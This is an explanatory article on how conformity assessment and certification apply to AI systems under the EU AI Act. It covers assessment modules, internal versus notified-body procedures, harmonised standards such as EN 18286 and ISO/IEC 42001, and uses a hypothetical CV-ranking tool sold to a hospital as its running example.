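# Conformity assessment of AI systems: which harms certification can and cannot cover

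## What is a conformity assessment?

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or organisation meets written requirements. Examples include a laboratory measuring the lead in a toy and an auditor checking a factory's quality records. If the requirements are met, someone issues a statement saying so, such as a certificate, a declaration or a mark on the product. The practice developed for manufactured goods, and governments and private certifiers now apply it to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires an assessment for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Other schemes are voluntary or come from city governments.

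Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and its brochure shows a certificate with the seal of a well-known testing firm. (Under the AI Act, makers of hiring software assess their own systems, so a certificate like this would be voluntary.) A hospital's personnel manager is deciding whether to order the tool. The seal might mean that the tool finds good nurses, or that it treats men and women alike. It might also mean only that the company stores CVs on encrypted servers, or that it has a written procedure for handling complaints. The manager can't tell from the seal alone which of these the testing firm checked.

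### The four parts of a certificate

The usual vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its terms let a reader break any certificate down into an object, a requirement, evidence and an attestation.

The object of a conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product, a service, a set of data, a design, a person or a single claim. For the CV tool, the object might be version 4 of the ranking software, the data the company trained it on, or the company's way of developing software in general, and a certificate for any of these could carry the same seal.

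In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a requirement is a stated need or expectation. It can be detailed ("the tool shall give the same CV the same score every time") or general ("the company shall take suitable steps against bias"). The assessment does not cover unstated expectations, however much the buyer cares about them. ISO/IEC do not define "conformity" on its own, which seems right because a tool can only conform to a particular requirement.

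Evidence is what the assessor looked at and how. It is often a sample, so the method of choosing the sample matters. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. For example, an assessor can verify the company's figure for how its tool ranked 5,000 old applications, but can at best confirm that the tool will plausibly work for nurses at this hospital.

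The attestation is the statement issued after someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that it shows the requirements are met. It has a scope, meaning the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it. To keep the statement valid, the issuer may repeat some of the checks at intervals, which is called surveillance. ISO/IEC note that the assurance an attestation gives is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. An assessment can also end in failure, though companies rarely publicize those results.

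Once the manager knows these parts, they might find that the certificate in the brochure is a certifier's attestation, based on a two-day audit, that the company's complaints procedure meets a named standard. That could be true and still not help the manager choose a nurse.

### Who assesses, and how

The issuer's relationship to the maker and users matters as much as the wording. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product or hires a consultant to do so under its control. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product checks it, as when the hospital tries the tool on last year's applications before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and some regulators as second parties, since they act for users. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

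The name of the resulting statement depends on who issues it. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party attestation about a product, process, service or organisation is called a certification, so "self-certified" is strictly a contradiction in terms. An assessor is independent if it is free from another's control or authority, even though the maker usually pays for the assessment.

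Assessors can test, inspect or audit an object. Testers follow a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object, and the result is often a number. Inspectors examine the object and judge whether it meets detailed requirements, or rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. Auditors gather information and evaluate how far the object, often an organisation's procedures, meets requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. Certification is the statement that a third party makes after the testing, inspection or audit.

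A separate standard governs the bodies that do each kind of work.

| Standard | Bodies it governs | What such a body might deliver for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The tool's error rate on 5,000 CVs |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An expert judgement on whether recruiters can follow the tool's explanations |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate that version 4 meets a named product standard |
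| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditors and certifiers of management systems | A certificate that the company's development procedures meet a named management standard |

These numbers on a certificate concern the assessor's competence and way of working. The requirement that the tool or company had to meet is in another document. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN and CENELEC, 2024) sorts the arrangement into five levels. The product or organisation under assessment is at the bottom, the rules for assessors are in the middle, and ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for the bodies that check the assessors, is at the top.

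That last kind of check is accreditation, in which an accreditation body attests that an assessor is competent and impartial for a specific activity. Under EU law, each country has a single national accreditation body, which acts as a public authority and is not-for-profit. The international ISO/IEC vocabulary also allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from contracts or market acceptance, so outside Europe it is worth asking who did the accrediting. Accreditation covers only the activity it was granted for, so a laboratory's accreditation to test batteries is not evidence that it can test ranking software.

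### Certifying a company and certifying its product

Buyers are most likely to confuse the last two rows of the table. A quality management system is an organisation's documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting what it makes. An auditor who certifies such a system checks whether the procedures exist and meet the standard, and whether staff follow them. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, is a standard of this type. A company with excellent procedures could still sell a good ranking tool and a poor one under the same certificate.

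According to CEN and CENELEC, software cannot be tested exhaustively, so product checks alone give too little assurance, and an assessor also has to examine how the maker develops the software and monitors it after sale. For this reason, assessors under the EU's former medical-device directives expected software makers to have their full quality system assessed, even where the law offered routes that relied more on checking the product. The newer medical-device regulations do not require this approach either, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen to do without it.

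This is an argument for looking at procedures as well as the product. It does not turn a finding about one into a finding about the other, and accreditation bodies treat them as separate skills. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe how the European association of accreditation bodies chose a standard for assessors who carry out the AI Act's third-party procedure. It settled on ISO/IEC 17065, the product standard, because the procedure involves more than an audit of the quality system: the assessor also examines the technical documentation of the AI system itself. For some machinery and radio equipment, where the assessor looks mainly at the maker's quality system, the association prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, but then it asks for auditors who know the product too. (Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body,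 so they know this machinery from the inside and also have a stake in it.)

### The European framework

The AI Act takes most of its mechanisms from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common pattern for product laws. The framework dates from 2008, and the European Commission (2025) counts 30 EU legal acts aligned with it, covering products as different as toys and lifts. One of its two main texts is a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, which is the policing of products already on sale. The other is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template from which legislators copy definitions, duties and assessment procedures when they write a law for a particular sector.

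In this pattern the law sets essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A law might require that a guard keep fingers away from a blade, and the standard would give the distance in millimetres. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Makers may also show that they meet the requirements without following the standard. For that reason the European Parliament and Council wanted essential requirements precise enough for an assessor to apply without a standard.

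Some of these laws require assessment by a third party, called a notified body, which an EU state has designated for the task and notified to the Commission. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence, but a state may do its own evaluation instead if it sends the Commission the evidence.

The process ends with the CE marking, the two letters on the back of most phone chargers. The maker affixes it to declare that the product meets all the EU requirements that apply, and takes full responsibility for that. Many people mistake it for an official seal of approval, but whether an outside body has examined the product depends on the law in question. A certification mark, by contrast, belongs to a certifier, who licenses it to those who meet its scheme, usually on a voluntary basis. The European Parliament and Council allow other marks next to the CE marking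 as long as they help protect consumers and deal with matters outside the EU's harmonised product law.

A product gets more or less outside checking depending on which module the legislator has picked. The 2008 decision offers eight basic modules, lettered A to H, and the legislator is supposed to choose among them in proportion to the risk.

| Module | Stage it covers | What the notified body does |
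|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | Nothing; the maker checks its own product |
| B | Design | Examines the design or a specimen and certifies the type |
| C | Production, after B | Nothing further; the maker checks that its output matches the type |
| D | Production, after B | Assesses the quality system for manufacture and final inspection |
| E | Production, after B | Assesses the quality system for final inspection and testing only |
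| F | Production, after B | Examines every product, or a random sample |
| G | Design and production | Verifies each individual product |
| H | Design and production | Assesses the maker's full quality system |

Numbered variants adjust these modules. For example, A1 adds supervised tests to A, and H1 adds an examination of the design to H. The AI Act's two procedures resemble A and H1. The choice of module determines what a certificate can be based on. Jacobs and colleagues point out that modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit of the maker's quality system, so an assessor may approve a specimen without examining how the company monitors its products after sale. Under plain H, the assessor concentrates on the quality system rather than on a specimen.

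The modules were also designed for factory-made goods. They separate design from production because some kettles off a production line may be worse than others, even when the design is the same. Copies of a program are identical, so any fault comes from the design or a later update.

The framework is under revision. The Commission held a public consultation from November 2025 to February 2026, partly to deal better with what it called inadequate practices of notified bodies. In March, the European Parliament (2026) published a timetable that scheduled a legislative proposal for the third quarter of 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the plan to group the revision with two related reviews as a "European product act". New modules would not change existing procedures immediately, since legislators would first have to write them into each sector's law.

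### Provider, deployer and four kinds of harm

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, that is the software company. The deployer, here the hospital, is whoever uses the system under its own authority. The system is assessed against its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. The company might specify that its tool helps a recruiter sort applications for office jobs, with the recruiter reading every CV. The hospital might instead let the tool reject nurses overnight without anyone checking its decisions.

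The 2008 framework makes conformity assessment the duty of the manufacturer alone, on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. That is surely right, but the hospital knows what cut-off score it has set and whether anyone ever opens the files of people who score below it.

People worry about several different things when they ask whether an AI system is safe to certify. One is that a product will physically injure someone, as when a warehouse robot fails to detect a worker and crushes their hand. Another is that a system will fail on a technical property that can be measured. For example, the CV tool might make more errors than its documentation states, or its scores might shift when only the applicant's name changes.

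Harm from use depends on what a deployer does with a system as well as on the system's properties. One hospital could use the CV tool as a second opinion for its recruiters, while another could use an identical copy as an automatic filter with no appeal. A good nurse might miss out on a job at the second hospital but not at the first.

Effects across a labour market are harder to attribute to any one party. If most hospitals in a country buy the same tool, an applicant it ranks low may be rejected by all of them. If the tool lets each hospital employ one fewer recruiter, a few thousand recruiters may have to look for other work because of several hundred separate purchases.

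## Which AI systems must be assessed in the European Union, and by whom?

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It bans a few practices, and companies may sell everything else without an assessment. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

### The product route and the use route

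The product route, in Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is a product under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex lists laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B lists laws with their own approval systems, such as those for cars and aircraft. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to Section B products, and legislators are supposed to write equivalent requirements into those laws instead.

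*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act, partly by tightening the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only makes a product faster or more convenient does not count. Software that plans the quickest path for a robot arm would therefore count if a bad plan could swing the arm into someone, but not if it would only waste time.

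The use route, in Article 6(2), depends on a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry includes software for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding promotions and dismissals, or monitoring performance. The hospital's CV tool is therefore high-risk, although no product law covers it.

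Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act names four cases, all of which can arise in recruitment. A program that puts CVs into a common format performs a narrow procedural task. One that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished assessment improves work a person has already completed. A third might flag where a recruiter departed from their usual grading pattern, without replacing the recruiter's judgement. A fourth might translate applications before anyone reads them, which is a preparatory task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by their likely job performance is therefore not exempt.

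The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. If it claims the exemption, it must write down its reasons before sale, show them to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The amending regulation kept these duties but cut some of the information that providers must register. No outsider checks the decision beforehand, so a provider that wrongly exempts its system also skips the assessment that might have caught the mistake.

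### Who assesses four example systems

Article 43 determines the assessment procedure for high-risk AI systems. The requirements are broadly the same for every high-risk system that the Act covers directly, but who checks them varies a great deal. The requirements concern risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

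A face recognition system that searches a stadium's camera feeds for people banned from the ground performs remote biometric identification, which is listed in point 1 of Annex III. (Unlocking a phone with your face does not count, because the phone only confirms that you are who you claim to be.) According to *Article 43* on the European Commission's website, a maker that has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications may choose between internal control, in which it assesses its own system and declares it compliant, and assessment by a notified body. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. A maker that has not fully applied either must go to a notified body.

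In an article published in July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues describe the standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act as still pending. Until those standards or common specifications exist, every maker of such a system needs a notified body to assess it. This rule is cautious, but notified bodies could have to carry out their first face recognition assessments without an agreed European standard.

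The maker can choose any notified body designated for this kind of system, unless the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. In those cases, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the copy of the Act on Springlex.

The company that makes the CV tool has no such choice. Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover everything on the list except biometrics. Even if the company wanted a notified body to examine the tool, it could not get a certificate under the Act and could only buy a voluntary one, like the certificate in the brochure.

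Sometimes the hospital itself has to do the assessment. Suppose the personnel manager sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying a hiring tool. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, so the hospital could have to carry out the full internal assessment of a system it did not build. The amending regulation requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives chatbot companies a strong reason to include that restriction in their terms.

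A program that looks for strokes on brain scans takes the product route. The EU's medical-device regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. Software that informs decisions which could cause a patient's death is in class III, and a notified body must assess it. The provider follows the device regulation's procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. For class III devices, Jacobs and colleagues find that the notified body either assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, or examines a specimen of the device and verifies the products.

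In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer have applied to them, although the Commission could have adopted specific rules later. On 7 May 2026 the Council and Parliament agreed to keep devices in Section A, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The matter may come back, because the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the separate revision of the device laws to become the main forum for it, in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

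Machinery moved to Section B in July 2026, so the EU's Machinery Regulation now governs its assessment. For example, the AI Act can still classify a camera system as high-risk if it stops a factory's robot arm when it detects a hand nearby, but the system is assessed under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

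Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker can ask it to examine a specimen, check each machine, or assess the full quality system. It is less clear what counts as "self-evolving". A maker might argue that a model it trained once and then froze does not evolve. If that argument succeeded, and nothing else about the machine required an outside assessment, the camera system would not be high-risk.

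### Internal control and outside assessment compared

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks that the provider carries out on itself. The European Commission's *Annex VII* covers much of the same material, but an outside notified body does the assessment and can ask for more evidence or refuse certification.

| Step | Annex VI: the provider | Annex VII: the notified body |
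|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Verifies that its own system meets the Act | Assesses the system and gives a reasoned decision |
| Technical documentation | Examines it to judge whether the AI meets the requirements | Examines it, with access to training and test data where necessary |
| Development and monitoring | Verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation | Covers these when it assesses the quality system |
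| Testing | Has no separate testing step | Can demand further tests, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Access to the trained model | Usually has it already | Can request it when other means have proved insufficient |
| Outcome | Declares conformity | Issues a certificate or refuses with reasons; the provider then declares conformity |
| After approval | Monitors its own system | Audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI again |

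The largest practical difference is probably in testing. A notified body that finds the company's bias tests inadequate must run adequate tests itself, whereas an employee who objects to them may be overruled so that the company can meet a launch date. If the notified body finds that the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Both procedures rely mostly on documents and tests, and neither is a trial in the customer's workplace. Small companies may supply the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

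A buyer can often tell the two procedures apart by the CE marking, which is followed by a notified body's identification number if one took part. The law prescribes internal control for the CV tool, so the absence of a number after its CE marking does not mean a step was missed.

### Why most listed uses get no outside assessment

The legislators explained this choice in recital 125, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act. Professional certifiers have worked mostly in product safety, and the systems in Annex III pose different kinds of risk. The recital therefore limits outside assessment of these systems "at least in an initial phase", except for biometrics.

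A certifier with decades of experience in pressure vessels and pacemakers does not necessarily know how to judge whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. Without that knowledge, it might approve a poor tool and give the maker an official certificate to show to customers and courts.

There is also a shortage of assessors. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that too few bodies would be available to review AI devices, which could "massively hinder" the AI Act. If Annex III systems needed the same bodies, hiring tools and exam-marking software would have to wait for assessment alongside stroke detectors. Team-NB's members sell these assessments, so they have an interest in quick designation, but that interest is unlikely to make them exaggerate a shortage that is a reason to give them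 less work.

Internal control, however, leaves the judgement to the provider, which has the most to gain from a favourable one. The assessors may be honest and careful, but a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality system, without the later audits that Annex VII requires. Other scholars have criticised the outside assessments too, because the Act entrusts them to private bodies under contract to the providers.

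The argument from experience should weaken with time, because certifiers are about to start assessing face recognition, which also raises questions of fundamental rights. Their record there will be imperfect evidence of how they might cope with other uses. People can usually establish whether a face recognition system picked the right person, but nobody can say with the same confidence whether a hiring tool picked the right nurse, because the hospital never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

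Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other uses in Annex III without a new law. The Commission has to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The amending regulation also introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a body can be designated to assess. The list has eleven codes for AI in Section A products, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology, but none for employment. To extend Annex VII to employment, the Commission would therefore have to add a code, which it also has the power to do.

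If it did, an assessor could check the CV tool's documentation, inspect its training data and repeat its tests, but could not see the hospital's cut-off score. This limits what outside assessment of hiring tools can be expected to achieve, but it does not justify leaving the tool itself unchecked.

### How older product laws decide what is high-risk

The product route has a different weakness. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the assessment procedures that each law in Section A, which still included machinery at the time, allows for each category of product. The procedures varied widely, and all eight basic modules of the 2008 framework appeared at least once, but H1, the module closest to Annex VII, was rare.

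Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters did not have AI in mind. A safety component that needed no outside check as a simple switch may still need none when the maker replaces the switch with a neural network. The AI Act's recitals acknowledge that AI can bring risks the older laws do not address, but the classification rule does not take those risks into account.

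Custom-made medical devices, which are made to a written prescription for one particular patient, are the clearest example. The medical-device regulation exempts all of them except class III implants from third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes. As a result, AI in most custom-made devices is not high-risk under the AI Act, and the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy do not apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the legislators never intended this, and point out that AI could be especially useful in personalised medicine. The July amendments did not close the gap.

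Some product laws, such as those for toys, let a maker avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. On a literal reading of Article 6(1), AI in a toy made to those standards would not be high-risk, because the maker does not have to involve a third party. Jacobs and colleagues argue for a broader reading, on which the toy's AI is high-risk and the maker may assess it alone only if it has also applied standards covering the AI requirements. The amending regulation fits their reading, because it lets makers of high-risk systems keep the option to rely on standards as long as those standards also cover all the AI requirements. So even an AI system classified as high-risk through the product route may not have been assessed by a third party.

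Jacobs and colleagues also examined what the assessor must check. Under the original Article 43(3), a notified body had to examine the AI system's technical documentation, but it had to assess the maker's quality management system only if the product law required that. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment added an assessment of the quality system but dropped the rules on examining the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, because where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, an assessor could approve the organisation without testing or inspecting its AI.

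The legislators did not adopt that version. The final Article 43(3), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires an assessment of the quality system and applies the parts of Annex VII on examining documentation, running further tests and gaining access to the model. It also includes the later audits. The adopted text therefore addresses the warning for products still in Section A.

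Article 43 no longer applies to machinery, so it does not determine whether assessors must examine both a specimen of the machine and the maker's quality system. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including some for quality management, but the amendment leaves that regulation's assessment procedures unchanged. A maker could still choose a procedure centred on a specimen or one centred on the quality system. Whether assessors examine both in practice will depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements and how notified bodies apply them.

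### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI on the product route. The legislators said that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

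Many systems will not need an assessment even then. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If the software company sells its CV tool to even one employer before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the outcome for the hospital may depend on whether it is publicly owned. The exemption gives software companies a reason to release early, but its effect is limited because they rarely go long without changing a product.

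The amendment also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, responsible for outside assessments of certain systems before sale (Article 75(1e)). These are systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays for them.

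For companies that build on their own models, the rule covers mostly face recognition and similar systems, because it excludes AI in Annex I products, and biometrics is the only area of Annex III with outside assessment. If a large AI developer sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would still assess it alone.

It is unclear how many notified bodies could do this work today. DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced on 10 March that it was the first to gain accreditation for biometric systems under the AI Act. BSI (2026), the British certification and standards organisation, announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. The Dutch accreditation council granted both accreditations, which cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

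A national authority must also designate both companies before they can act as notified bodies, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification*. The rules for this have applied since August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that some member states had not formally designated their authorities a week before that deadline. In May 2026, Team-NB wrote in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that it expected the designation of notified bodies might begin only in early 2027. If so, there may still be no notified bodies under the AI Act. There were 51 under the medical-device rules as of October 2025, more than eight years after the EU adopted those rules, according to MedTech Dive.

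To ease the shortage, the amending regulation lets bodies already notified under a Section A law assess AI in the products that law covers, provided that authorities have checked them against certain independence and competence requirements. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end before the product rules start to apply. The article itself sets only the application deadline, so a body awaiting a decision on its application may have to find out which reading its national authority prefers.

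It is also unclear whether the Commission has put forward its planned revision of the New Legislative Framework. The law firm MAAK Law reports that the Commission has put forward a proposal on standardisation, which is part of the same package.

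## What does meeting a standard prove?

The AI Act's requirements are general. For example, training data must be sufficiently representative, and a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company that makes the CV tool has to work out what that means for ranking nurses, and under internal control no outsider checks its interpretation before the tool is sold. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. A company that follows one also gets the presumption of conformity, so a standard can affect who wins a dispute about whether the company obeyed the law.

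### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

The European Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies to write standards. It made its first request for AI in May 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced that request in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas the standards should cover: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, the provider's quality management system, and conformity assessment.

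The request went to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. They had set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Experts apply to take part through a national standards body. European Commission officials also attend the meetings. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven officials were registered with the committee. It said they explain what the law requires and point out problems early, but cannot vote and do not draft.

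When a draft is ready, the standards bodies open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national member. The members then normally hold a formal vote. A text that passes becomes a European standard, but following it does not yet give companies a presumption of conformity with the law.

The Commission reviews a finished standard before giving it legal effect. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. When about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. If the Commission is satisfied with the final text, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can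 still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Only one AI standard is known to have completed this process. EN 18286:2026 covers the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires. Its draft went out for enquiry in autumn 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

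EN 18286 is a slightly odd standard to come first, because it is almost entirely about the company behind a product. Another item on the Commission's checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company. That focus on the company is reasonable because Article 17 has it too, but it limits what a buyer can learn from the standard.

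### What the presumption changes

The presumption moves the burden of proof. Suppose a market surveillance authority suspects that the software company has no proper procedure for handling errors in its CV tool. If the company has followed a standard it wrote itself, it has to persuade the authority that its procedure satisfies Article 17, whereas if it has followed EN 18286, the authority has to show that the procedure does not.

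This presumption is a rule about who must prove what. Neither the tool nor the evidence about it changes when the Official Journal cites the standard. The hospital's personnel manager should therefore be careful with a brochure that describes the tool as "presumed compliant".

The presumption also applies only if the company meets the standard. For a hiring tool, the company may be the only one that has checked. It compares its own procedures with EN 18286 and declares that they match. An authority that doubts the declaration can start by challenging whether the company meets the standard, and may never need to argue about Article 17. A voluntary certificate from a competent auditor would make the company's claim more credible but would not strengthen the presumption in law.

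Each harmonised standard has an Annex ZA, which links its clauses to the legal requirements they are intended to cover. Under the usual wording of these annexes, a company that meets the standard's normative (binding) clauses gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements listed in the annex and only within the standard's scope. The presumption lasts only while the standard's reference stays in the Official Journal. A company that meets only part of a standard gets the presumption only for the requirements whose clauses it has met in full.

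There is a small legal doubt about whether the presumption extends to quality management, the subject of EN 18286. Quality management is in Article 17 of the Act, but a recital to the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. The Commission evidently thinks the presumption can extend to Article 17, because it has assessed standards for this purpose, but a court could take a stricter view.

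Makers of face recognition systems still need a notified body after the citation, because a quality management standard doesn't cover the requirements for the system itself.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 now gives providers a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17. After five years of committee work, the enthusiasm in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* ("This standard changes everything") is understandable. The hospital gains less than providers do because of how the committee defined "quality".

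In ordinary quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard. A company could therefore meet the draft standard with a lawful, well-documented tool that is mediocre at finding nurses.

The table lists the main items in Article 17 beside the headings of the draft clauses that deal with them. The last column gives a question about the CV tool that would still be open if the company met those clauses.

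| Article 17 requires | Clauses in the October 2025 draft | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including the technical specifications to apply | Strategy for regulatory compliance | Are the measures the company chose good enough? |
| Procedures for design, development and testing | Inception, design and development; Verification and validation | How many good nurses does the tool rank too low? |
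| Procedures for managing data | Data management | Do the training CVs resemble those of this hospital's applicants? |
| A risk management system | Actions to address risks | Did the company think of a hospital with no human reviewer? |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents | Post-market monitoring; Reporting serious incidents | Will hospitals notice errors and report them? |
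| Communication with authorities, and record-keeping | Communication; Documented information | Are the records accurate? |
| Management of resources, including supplies | Resources; Supply chain | Can the company cope if its model supplier changes the model? |
| A framework of accountability | Roles, responsibility, and authorities | Can the responsible manager really stop a launch? |

An auditor could investigate several of these questions, and a good one would. But the answers vary between companies that all meet the standard.

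The first row matters most because it concerns the requirements for the tool itself. Under the draft, a provider must have a strategy for meeting each requirement and must choose among four kinds of support: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or other technical solutions. The committee's example of the last kind is a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on a solution it developed itself, based on a detailed risk assessment.

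Someone checking the CV tool might therefore find a complete, orderly file explaining that the company tests for bias with a method its own engineers devised. The file could satisfy EN 18286, the quality management standard, but meeting that standard does not give the company a presumption that the method meets the Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

### Consulting the people affected

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility. To claim that it meets the standard, a company must do everything marked "shall" but can ignore every "should".

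Under EN 18286, consulting the people an AI system affects is at most recommended ("should"). *Artificial Intelligence* puts its procedures for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights in Annex A, which is labelled "informative", meaning it gives guidance, not requirements. Elsewhere in the draft, a note lists methods that "can" be used to check how well a provider has controlled risks to rights, including consultation with affected people or groups that represent them, testing in real conditions, review by independent experts, and discussions with the public bodies that enforce those rights.

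So the software company could meet EN 18286 without consulting a single job applicant, nurse or trade union, and a certificate to the standard is not evidence that it did. Consulting them would not strengthen its presumption of conformity, but it might improve the tool, since applicants know things about their own CVs that engineers don't, such as why a nurse might have a three-year gap. There is a practical reason to keep consultation optional, because a five-person company can't easily organise a representative one, and a compulsory one could become a form that people fill in and nobody reads.

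### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. The software company and the hospital could each get a certificate for a scope it chooses, but the certificate would not certify any individual AI system.

The European Commission considered using this standard for Article 17, which would have saved JTC 21 a good deal of work, but decided against it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it explained that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and that their management systems have different overall aims.

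The two standards define risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and the organisation considers it in relation to its own objectives. In the draft of EN 18286, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. If the CV tool wrongly rejects older nurses who never find out, they are harmed even though the company's objectives may be unaffected.

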